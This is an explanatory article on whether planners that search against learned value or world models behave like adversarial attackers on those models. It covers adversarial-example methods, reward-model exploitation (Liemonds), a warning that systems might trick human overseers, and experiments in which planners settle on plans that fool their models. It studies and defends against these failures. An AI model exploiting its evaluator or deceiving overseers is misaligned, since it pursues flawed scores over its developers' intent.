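# Is a planner that searches against a learned value model an adversarial attacker?

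## What are adversarial examples, value models and planners?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a well-known case, an attacker alters the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) labels the result a gibbon with high confidence. A value model is a trained model that scores states, outcomes or plans by how good they are. A planner is a procedure that searches sequences of actions for the one with the best predicted score.

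AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend. A common argument in the field is that a planner looking for the plan its value model scores highest runs the same kind of search as an attacker looking for a picture that a classifier mislabels. If so, small errors in the learned values would become large failures, because the search would find them. Whether the argument is right depends partly on what the terms mean, and researchers do not all use them the same way.

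### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The term "adversarial examples" dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every network and every picture they tried. The classifier AlexNet labeled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage than these tailored changes. A classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right when random noise made them hardly readable, but it got none right after tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large.

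Most later work uses a narrow definition in this spirit: an adversarial example is a small change to a natural input that makes the model err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimization problem. With a cap on the size of the change, it reads:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

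Here x is the natural input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets more wrong. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. A common choice is the maximum norm, under which the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. An ε of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

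The broad definition requires neither a natural starting point nor a small change. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted the broad definition and noted that the literature had no consistent one. It argued for the broad definition on security grounds. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video, or film it off a television screen, to get it past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers don't mind the alteration, but because it is obvious, the narrow definition excludes this attack on a learned model.

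The choice of definition matters for planners. A planner usually builds a plan from scratch instead of altering a natural one, so a plan that its value model wrongly rates highly will often be an adversarial example only in the broad sense. Even then, the word "intentionally" is a problem, because a planner's objective is a high score, not a mistake. Some researchers ignore the question of intent. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, optimized a mosaic of colored blocks until a classifier gave it a 0.99 probability of being a tabby cat, and they count such images as adversarial examples "in a broad sense". Accepting that usage already grants part of the comparison between planners and attackers, while requiring small changes to natural inputs rejects most of it, but neither definition is evidence about how planners behave.

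### Why tiny changes add up

Engineers train a neural network by computing the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter so that the loss falls. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the same calculation can also show how to adjust each pixel of an input image so that the loss rises.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the source of the panda picture, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

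x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For each pixel value, the attacker checks only whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss, then changes it by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks repeat this many times with smaller steps, bringing the image back within the allowed distance whenever a step takes it outside.

A linear score shows why this works so well. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so an attacker who wants a higher score raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. Each change raises the score, so changing n values by ε each raises it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights.

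A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, about 0.031. Each value then contributes only about 0.0003 to the change in the score, but together they move it by about 47.

If a coin flip instead decides the direction of each change, and the size stays the same, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and the typical departure from zero is ε × m × √n, about 0.12. The two perturbations are equally large by the maximum norm, but the aligned one has nearly 400 times the effect. That ratio is √n, so a picture with four times as many values would double it. In high dimensions, many tiny changes add up to a large one if they are aligned, and a search guided by the model can align them. Testing a model with random noise therefore gives almost no warning of this effect.

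Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With an ε of 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on the altered ones.

They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are close enough to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this in networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. If the explanation held, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different ones, and the networks crossed between pieces more often along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The arithmetic above therefore proves that a linear model with many inputs can be vulnerable, but it does not establish why deep networks are.

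The usual defense is adversarial training, or training a model on inputs found by attacking it, with the correct labels attached. RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack. As of 2026, its top entry labels 93.68% of small test photographs correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack at an ε of 8/255. A normally trained network's accuracy drops from 94.78% to zero under attack.

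### Learned evaluators and their errors

An attack of this kind needs only a trained model whose output serves as a score. We can call any such model a "learned evaluator". One example is a value model, which in a chess program might take a board position and estimate the chance of winning. Another is a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. Developers usually train reward models on human preferences. People pick the better of two responses to the same request, and training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the preferred response higher.

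Each of these models stands in for something else. Call the true value V(x): how good the outcome x is by the standard that the evaluator was meant to learn. Call the evaluator's score V̂(x). The evaluator error is the difference,

e(x) = V̂(x) − V(x)

and it is positive where the model overrates an outcome. Developers can estimate the average size of this error by checking scores against human judgments on a sample of ordinary cases. They have no comparable check on the error at whichever input a search will end up selecting. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* states the resulting worry for AI systems: a function that judges actions correctly almost always on natural inputs may still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

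This worry is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it, as when a school teaches to the test. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as one instance of the law. The law covers several distinct mechanisms, from selecting options that scored well by chance to optimizing so far that it reaches extreme cases.

Natural inputs, such as pictures of actual things, fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs. Researchers call this region the data manifold. An input is on-manifold if it lies inside the region and off-manifold otherwise. Almost any list of 150,528 pixel values picked at random is off-manifold and looks like television static. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that natural images of a single kind of object vary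 in only about 20 effective dimensions, out of the 150,528 available. Training data and ordinary test data are both on-manifold, so even a model that tests well has not been tested over nearly all of the space.

The idea also applies to plans, though less exactly. Recorded trips through a building would occupy a thin region of the space of all possible motor command sequences, most of which make a robot twitch in place.

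### Planners and policies

To score a plan before carrying it out, a planner needs a prediction of where the plan leads. In the systems discussed here, that prediction comes from a world model, a learned model of what follows from a sequence of actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact example, trained on recorded camera frames and the actions taken between them, with no information about which outcomes were desirable. The model's encoder compresses a frame into a short list of numbers, and its predictor takes that list and an action and outputs the list for the next moment. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor with the next action forecasts a whole trajectory.

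Planning is then an optimization problem. Write s for the current state, a₁, …, a_H for a sequence of H actions, and f̂ for the world model. The planner looks for

a* = argmax V̂( f̂(s, a₁, …, a_H) )

which is the action sequence whose predicted future has the highest learned value. Different systems fill in V̂ differently. Maes and colleagues give the planner a picture of the goal and measure how far the predicted final state lies from it, so that the best plan has the smallest distance. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), the score is the total reward that the learned model predicts along the way.

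The formula contains two learned parts, and either can be wrong. The world model may predict a future that will not happen, or the evaluator may overrate a future that the world model predicted correctly. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial when the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed.

There are far too many action sequences to try them all. A widely used shortcut is the cross-entropy method, which *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for research on world models, implements in this form:

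1. Sample a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Score each one with the world model and the evaluator.
3. Keep the sequences with the best scores, known as the elites.
4. Refit the distribution to the elites, by setting its mean and spread to theirs, and go back to the first step.

Each round shifts the distribution toward sequences that score well and narrows it. After the last round, the planner returns the distribution's mean. The planner that Tian and colleagues studied runs 30 rounds, drawing 300 sequences in each and keeping the best 30, so it scores 9,000 candidates to produce one plan of 25 actions. It needs only the candidates' scores and uses no gradients.

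A robot using model predictive control carries out only the first few actions of its plan, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. This limits the harm from prediction errors that build up over a long forecast.

Tree search suits problems with separate choices, such as the moves of a board game. The planner builds a tree of possible continuations, scores the positions at the tips with a value model, and passes those scores back to the moves that lead there. Many versions expand high-scoring branches more than others, which lets them look further ahead along those branches.

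Other systems run no search when they act. A policy is a model that chooses actions or responses directly, and the optimization takes place beforehand, when training adjusts the policy so that its choices receive higher scores. A language model trained against a reward model is a policy of this kind. Here too a learned evaluator is under pressure, and researchers want to know how much. A standard gauge is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀:

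KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) over responses x drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as π favors responses that π₀ rarely gave. Suppose the starting policy gave a response to a question one time in a hundred and the optimized policy gives it every time. The divergence for that question is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. If the starting policy gave the response one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8.

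## Why call a planner an attacker on its own value model?

The argument for calling a planner an attacker is based on what its search finds, since the planner does not aim at mistakes. If a value model gives some bad plans extremely high scores, a search for high scores favors those plans.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of open research questions, said that in some sense a machine-learning system has an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". The system gains from any flaw in how its designers specified the reward, and the reward function is usually fixed and cannot respond. Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, applied the idea to a neural network that has learned to estimate how strongly a state of the world shows the features people value. If an AI system can change the state to raise the estimate, Mind wrote, this is "just the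 standard problem of adversarial examples".

In February 2023 DragonGod, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked why the safety of a powerful AI system should have to withstand an adversary at all. A public chatbot has adversaries, since some users deliberately try to break it. But a system that tries to break its own safety properties has already gone wrong, so it seemed odd to DragonGod to start by imagining such a system.

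A reply in the discussion located the adversary in the agent's own planning module. The example was an agent that uses tree search with a value network, a world model and an action network that proposes promising actions. On this account, the value network is the target and the rest of the agent is the attacker, because the search, action network and world model are used together to find whatever maximizes the value network's output, and the largest outputs may well be mistakes.

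### What the claim assumes

The strongest form of the claim does not require the planner to know about the errors in its value model. It needs four premises:

1. The value model gives very high scores to some bad plans.
2. The search can reach at least one of those plans.
3. That plan outscores every good plan that the search finds.
4. Nothing else in the system stops the plan before the system carries it out.

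If all four are true, the system carries out a bad plan. This follows logically, so the dispute is over how often all four are true at once.

The first premise has the most support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that a learned reward function over a high-dimensional space may be exploitable if it has absurdly high values along just one dimension. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives as its best guess that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every machine-learning system of the time that solved a non-trivial task. Great skill does not seem to remove the errors. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. KataGo chooses moves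 by tree search with a neural network's evaluations, and extra search made it harder to beat, but it could still be beaten. This is evidence that the errors exist, but it is weaker evidence about planners, because an opponent trained to win found the errors, not KataGo's own search.

An evaluator that gives one point to a single plan written in advance, and zero to every other plan, cannot overrate anything. But it is useless for finding plans that its designers could not have written themselves, which is the usual reason for building a planner.

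Whether the search can reach a bad plan depends on how much computing power it has, how the planner generates candidates, and which actions are physically possible.

The third premise can be made exact. Let g be the best good plan that the search finds, and suppose the value model scores it correctly. Let b be a bad plan that the model overrates by e(b). The planner chooses b over g when

e(b) > V(g) − V(b)

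The right-hand side is the loss from the mistake, which is the true value of the good plan minus that of the bad one. So the error must be larger than the loss it causes. If the error were at most δ in either direction on every plan the search could reach, the planner could never lose more than 2δ by trusting its scores. The argument therefore needs errors that are small on average but very large in a few places, and the common statement that small errors become large failures is a little loose.

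As for the last premise, the obvious safeguard is a person who watches the system and corrects it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a system may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to trick the people as well. A developer could also cap the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a cap can rule out rare strategies with extreme scores, but it does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Another option is a filter that rejects suspicious plans. If the filter is also a learned model, though, the two models form a combined evaluator, and the first premise applies to it.

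### Diamonds and Liemonds

In an example from the discussion of DragonGod's question, developers want an agent that makes diamonds, and they train a value model to recognize them. The model learns the concept well but not perfectly, and it also gives the maximum score to "Liemonds", fake diamonds that are far cheaper to produce.

Suppose the same resources make either 100 diamonds or 10,000 Liemonds, and the value model awards one point per stone of either kind. The diamond plan scores 100 and the Liemond plan scores 10,000, although the Liemond plan's true value is zero. A planner that compares the two will make Liemonds. If Liemonds took more resources to make than diamonds, the value model would have the same error, but the planner would make diamonds and the error would do no harm.

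In this story the agent did extremely well by its value model, the only standard it has. It was not careless, and it did not tamper with the model. The inputs are adversarial only from the developers' point of view.

Some alignment researchers extend the argument to any design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's sole aim is a high grade. They argue that such an actor is searching for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. Picking an easy goal doesn't help, because a grader for planting flowers has the same problem as a grader for human values. The problem also remains when the grader is just a mathematical function that the actor applies to imagined plans, with no physical object to tamper with.

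Their main illustration is a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares only about how she would rate the day's work. The two behave alike at first. As they grow cleverer, the second child learns what besides hard work sways the mother's ratings, and uses it to choose plans. The first child has no reason to look for such plans. The researchers compare building an agent like the second child to building a toaster with a small refrigerator that fights its heating element. They conclude that developers should avoid this design altogether, rather than try to build a grader that the agent can't exploit.

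Critics answer that this advice is hard to follow. Generating several plans and picking the best is useful, and nobody has shown a safe method that works as well. Developers will use planning as long as it stays useful, so someone will still have to make the thing it optimizes safe. The advice also assumes that developers would notice when a system plans this way, but a system could learn to do so internally without anyone designing a planner into it.

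### Attacker and planner compared

The usual attack on an image classifier differs from a planner's search in several ways.

| | Attacker on a classifier | Planner with a value model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wrong output | A high predicted score |
| Starting point | Usually a natural picture | Usually random sequences of actions |
| Permitted inputs | Any change to the pixels up to a set size | Any sequence of available actions, as the world model predicts its results |
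| Access to the model | Anything from none to complete | At least the score of every plan it tries |
| Knowledge of the true answer | The picture's correct label | None beyond the value model's estimate |

A planner can query its value model, so it always has at least the access of a gray-box attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes black-box attackers, who know only in general terms how the target works, from gray-box attackers, who can query it, and white-box attackers, who have its weights and code. A cross-entropy planner may query its value model thousands of times for one plan, and a planner that uses gradients gets white-box information. The planner does not have to be clever to benefit from this access. FAR.AI's researchers note that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid process, such as the gradient descent that trains a neural network.

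The planner is also less constrained than an attacker under the narrow definition, since its plans may be unlike any in the training data. But it can only choose actions, so it cannot give the value model arbitrary numerical inputs.

The attacker and the planner differ most in their objectives, because they know different things. The attacker starts with a picture whose label is known and makes a change too small to alter what the picture shows. The true answer stays fixed, so any change in the output toward a wrong label is error. In the notation for evaluators, V̂ = V + e, so if V is fixed, the only way to raise V̂ is to raise e.

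When a planner changes its plan, the true value V can change too, because some plans really are better than others. A search that raises V̂ may therefore be raising V, e or both, and the planner cannot distinguish these cases without access to V. A successful search may have found an excellent plan, whereas a successful attack is a mistake by construction. The highest of many uncertain scores still tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse, but the size of this effect depends on how the errors compare with the real differences between plans.

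### The objection that no adversary exists

Some critics accept that planners can go wrong but reject the comparison to an attacker as only an intuition pump, which makes a conclusion feel natural without supporting it. They argue that in Goodhart's law, the AI system selects an input to maximize something. The model may turn out to handle that input badly, but that isn't why the system selected it. On this view, Goodhart's law and adversarial attacks share only the facts that models make errors and make more of them on unfamiliar inputs, which are already called classification error and distribution shift.

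One of these critics supports the objection with a calculation. Take a model that is 99% accurate and a second model that is 99.9% accurate, and assume that their mistakes are independent. Someone who owns the second model and can query the first looks for inputs on which they disagree. For a yes-or-no question and 100,000 inputs, the expected results are:

- On 999 inputs, only the first model is wrong (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.999).
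- On 99 inputs, only the second model is wrong (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.99).
- On 1 input, both are wrong, so they agree.

The models disagree on 1,098 inputs, or about one in every 91, and the first model is the one that is wrong in 999 of those cases, about 10 out of 11. So an "attack" on a very good model takes almost no effort, and the only complete defense is a model that never makes a mistake. The critic concludes that solving adversarial examples is close to getting every problem right, and is therefore a poor guide to what alignment in particular needs.

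A commenter replied that the calculation would count too many inputs as adversarial examples. In the commenter's example, one cat detector is perfect and another also labels close-ups of the sun as cats. By the same reasoning, photographs of the sun would count as adversarial examples, even though they are far from any picture an attacker would start from. The critic answered by adopting the broad definition, under which a photograph of the sun qualifies if someone can deliberately find one that the detector calls a cat. The two sides disagree here about which definition to use, and neither is wrong about what the detectors do.

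A more serious limit of the calculation as an argument about planners is that its attacker uses a better model of the truth to pick out the other model's mistakes, and a planner has no second model. The calculation also treats all mistakes alike, although a planner is exposed only to those that raise an option's score above that of the best accurately scored option. It shows that errors are easy to find for someone who can recognize them, but not how often a search that cannot recognize them will select one.

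The same critic proposed a test that would fit the alignment problem better. An AI system receives examples of an unknown function, some of them perhaps mislabeled, and must name the input where it expects the function to be highest. The tester limits which inputs the system may choose, and the system may decline to choose. The classic attack is an unusual special case of this test, in which the system has only two options and someone who has inspected its model has designed them to deceive it. Such cases rarely arise in practice. Having more options could even make the task easier, since the system could choose one that people have already labeled as good.

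That last point is correct about what a system could do, but whether the system does it depends on how it chooses. A familiar good option protects a planner only if the planner takes it, and a planner that always takes the highest-scoring option will pass it over as soon as another scores higher. A search that keeps generating new options can produce a higher-scoring one without anyone rigging the choices. The critic also concedes that past good behavior often cannot simply be repeated, because particular circumstances made it good.

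### Systems that do not take the top score

The claim doesn't apply to systems in which nothing pushes toward high scores, such as a language model trained only to predict text. Users may attack such a model, but the model doesn't search against an evaluator of its own. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar division among methods that use a second AI system to help align a main one. It rates the main system's incentive to exploit its helper as high when the helper is a reward model that supplies the training signal, since exploiting the helper is then part of the training objective, and as low when the main system only imitates demonstrations. These ratings are the researchers' subjective judgments. Imitation also has a drawback, since it limits the main system to around human performance.

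A further objection is that a capable trained agent may not maximize its value model's output either. Training rewarded the agent for getting diamonds, so it learned to think about mines and jewelers, not about loopholes in its own concept of a diamond. Its goal when planning is to get diamonds, just as a person who wants a million dollars does not try to become falsely convinced of having it. Making Liemonds takes different steps from making diamonds, so the agent would not stumble into it. Defenders of the claim reply that a clever agent, like an inventor, can think of a plan without having been rewarded for it before. They also argue that an agent trained to suit its value model absorbs the model's quirks. If the model overrates blue diamonds, an agent that finds a bucket of blue paint may use it to paint diamonds. How such agents reason remains unsettled, but the objection does show that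 having a value model is different from searching for its maximum.

Some cases are intermediate. Suppose an image generator trained on photographs of faces produces 10,000 pictures, and a face classifier with known weaknesses picks the five it scores highest. An opponent of the claim predicted that all five would still be faces, because the generator hardly ever produces anything else. If one picture in a million would fool the classifier, a batch of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. If one in a thousand would, the batch will contain about ten. The search ranks by score in both cases, but in the first the generator is very unlikely to produce a picture that fools the classifier. This protection weakens as the search draws more samples, and disappears if the search starts adjusting the generator to raise the scores.

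Both sides of the diamond exchange agree that if an agent goes through the possible futures and favors them according to their scores, its value model has to withstand adversarial inputs. The opponent of the claim doubts that competent agents will work this way, since considering every plan is hopelessly wasteful. The defender thinks that efficient approximations would inherit the problem. The claim therefore depends on the search ranking plans by score and being able to reach the value model's errors. Cross-entropy planners, for example, do rank plans by score.

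## How often do real planners settle on plans that only fool their model?

Researchers can test the claim directly by letting a planner search against a learned world model, carrying out its plan in a simulator, and comparing the result with the prediction. In most of these experiments, the planner minimizes a cost, usually the predicted distance to a goal, so a low cost corresponds to a high score.

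### Planners that follow gradients

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, "Planning is effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model." "Forward model" is another name for a world model.

One example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. A neural network learned to predict the reactor's measurements from about half a million steps of operation under conventional controllers. A gradient-based optimizer then used the network to plan 30 hours of valve settings, aiming to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour without exceeding a pressure limit. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. In the simulator, the reactor's behavior differed greatly from the network's forecast, and the pressure exceeded the limit.

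They also compared two standard control tasks. In Cartpole, the agent uses one control to balance a pole on a moving cart. In Half-cheetah, it drives six joints to make a two-legged body run. On Cartpole, the plans earned about as much reward as the model predicted. On Half-cheetah, the plans found by Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, earned much less than the high rewards predicted. The gap was smaller for the cross-entropy method (CEM), which only samples plans and scores them. Boney and colleagues concluded that exploitation is mainly a problem when there are many controls. That can't be the whole explanation, since the reactor has only three controls. The Cartpole model was also very accurate after a few episodes, which left little to exploit.

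In a longer test on Half-cheetah, the agent replanned after every action. CEM earned an average return of 10,955, but Adam failed completely, driving the simulator into unstable states. The test was then repeated with a penalty for unfamiliar plans, set by how much a second network, trained to remove noise from recorded trajectories, altered each plan. Adam then earned 12,796 and CEM 12,967. The world models were the same as before, so Adam had failed because its search led to unfamiliar plans, not because it was too weak to find good ones.

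Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found the same contrast in a model that plans from images. On 50 trajectories from a maze task, they compared the predicted distance to the goal with the actual distance in the simulator. A gradient-based planner steadily reduced the predicted distance, but the actual distance did not fall with it. CEM showed almost no gap between the two. Of the remedies they tried, a form of adversarial training worked best.

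*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) shows one reason gradients cause trouble. Some planners adjust the intermediate states of a trajectory as well as the actions, and only later make the two consistent. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny change to the numbers describing a state far from the goal could make the world model predict the goal as the next state, even with the action set to zero. Such a change is nearly an adversarial example in the narrow sense, and they make that comparison too.

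Their planner, GRASP, therefore ignores the gradients that pass through the world model's state inputs and keeps those for the actions. This raised the success rate from 46.6% to 59.0% on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. But they measured success inside the learned world model, so the figures do not show how many plans would have worked in the simulator. A planner that chooses only actions also cannot make such a change directly.

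### Longer searches and worse plans

CEM looked fairly safe in these results, but Tian and colleagues tested it more closely. Most benchmarks report success after the agent has replanned several times, which hides the quality of any single plan. Tian and colleagues instead ran one search of the usual 30 iterations per problem and executed the current plan from the starting position after every iteration.

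Their clearest case is the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that a pretrained vision network would extract from future images. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 search iterations and fell to 39% after 30. A search of 60 iterations ended at 28%. Over the 30 iterations, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, computed from the image the simulator actually reached, rose after iteration 11.

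To measure the effect, Tian and colleagues counted the problems that a planner solved in at least one iteration. They defined its adversarial rate as the share of those problems that its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration and its final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. This is a bigger loss than the drop from 56% to 39% suggests, because different iterations solved different problems. The measure slightly favors the earlier plans, since one success in 30 attempts counts as solving a problem. But on all 61 Wall problems where they could compare the two plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. The search had moved from a good plan to a bad one because the model overrated the bad plan by more than the real difference between them.

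The test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The planners included CEM and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which weights all the candidates by their scores instead of keeping a fixed number of elites.

| World model | Task | Planner | Problems solved at some iteration | Of these, failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
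| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
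| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Across all 13, the final plans failed on 346 of the 1,559 solved problems, about 22%. The 0% loss for PointMaze agrees with what Agrawal and colleagues saw when they ran CEM on that task.

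### The faulty labels behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures of DINO-WM on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. For every unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored position labels. The world model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on validation data looked normal.

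Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised the success rate of its final plans from 39% to 82%. Extra training alone did not produce these gains, since on a set of 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached 84% success with corrected labels but only 42% with the original ones.

The two highest rates in the table come from a fixable data error, so they probably overstate the rates to expect from clean data. Without those two rows, the share of lost problems falls from 22% to about 16%. Tian and colleagues report no such error for Reacher or Cube.

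Another measurement helps explain why the plans get worse late in the search. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. At iteration 20, only 44% was, and the rest was model error. This is probably because the early iterations discard the plainly bad plans and leave similar ones, so the model's errors have more effect on which plan is chosen.

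### Why simple filters miss these plans

An obvious safeguard is to forbid extreme actions. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) illustrates the problem this would address with a single search on Push-T. CEM pushed the predicted cost below that of an expert's solution, from 4.75 to 4.40, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper does not report whether that plan failed.

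Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to the range found in the training data. On Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, clipping cut the rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered the final success rate from 77% to 70%.

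They also looked for a score that would flag bad plans. They judged each score by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example had 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. All these scores rely on the predicted future, which the planner has already optimized to look like success. Scores based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, at up to 0.63, but no better on Cube.

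### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that should produce the predicted future. Tian and colleagues use these actions in what they call a round-trip check. They train a small network on pairs of consecutive states from the training data to estimate the action that led from one to the other. They then apply this network to the states that the world model predicts for a candidate plan. If the estimated actions differ from the planned ones, the plan is inconsistent with the predicted states.

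One complication is that these world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. An agent that takes three steps right and two steps left ends up where one step right would have taken it. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. The planner minimizes

c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + λ · r(a)

where ĉ is the predicted cost of plan a, r is the average squared mismatch between the estimated and planned sums, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A good plan g beats a bad plan b that the model prefers when

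λ · [ r(b) − r(g) ] > ĉ(g) − ĉ(b)

The check therefore only has to penalize the bad candidates for a given problem enough to change the ranking, even if it can't identify bad plans in general.

With the check, CEM's final plans succeeded on 76% of Wall problems instead of 39%, and the adversarial rate fell to 10%. This came close to the result with corrected labels, although the world model still had the faulty labels. Success rose from 64% to 79% on Cube, and from 56% to 94% for MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

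It helped little where the planner had lost few problems, and it sometimes lowered the success rate. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67% to 52%. In Reacher, the agent controls the torques on an arm's joints, and the effects of its actions don't simply add up. Success there rose only from 37% to 41%, despite an adversarial rate of 47%.

The check is also a learned model, so a planner that uses it searches against a combined evaluator. The planner may be able to exploit the check too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 iterations, success with the check dropped from 76% to 65% on Wall but rose slightly on Cube.

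### When more search helps

Other studies from 2026 are more favorable to search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a search of 320 candidates with the standard search of 9,000, using JEPA-WM and DINO-WM on three tasks. The larger search did better with both models on every task. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, the success rate of a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. It rose even on Wall, from 27.1% to 73.6% with JEPA-WM and from 16.0% to 64.6% with DINO-WM. These results don't rule out a decline late in the search. Tian and colleagues also saw success rise for the first 11 iterations on Wall, and comparing only two budgets could miss a peak between them.

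Zhang and Li also found that ranking candidates by score adds almost nothing by the end of a large search. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, the top-scored candidate in the final round succeeded 75.7% of the time, and a random candidate from the same round succeeded 76.9% of the time. The search had reached a good region, and the score no longer helped to pick out the better plans within it.

A plan can fail because the planner never tried a good one, so failure alone does not prove that the planner exploited errors in its model. *IMWM* (2026) demonstrated this by replacing the learned world model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, while keeping the same cost function and search budget. Success barely improved overall, and on one task it fell.

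*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates search failures from scoring failures by using tasks with a known solution. If the known solution scored better under the planner's own cost than every plan the search had tried, the search had missed a good plan, and the failure was a search failure. If a plan the search had tried scored at least as well as the known solution, it was a scoring failure. With DINO-WM on Push-T, 29 of 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 were scoring failures.

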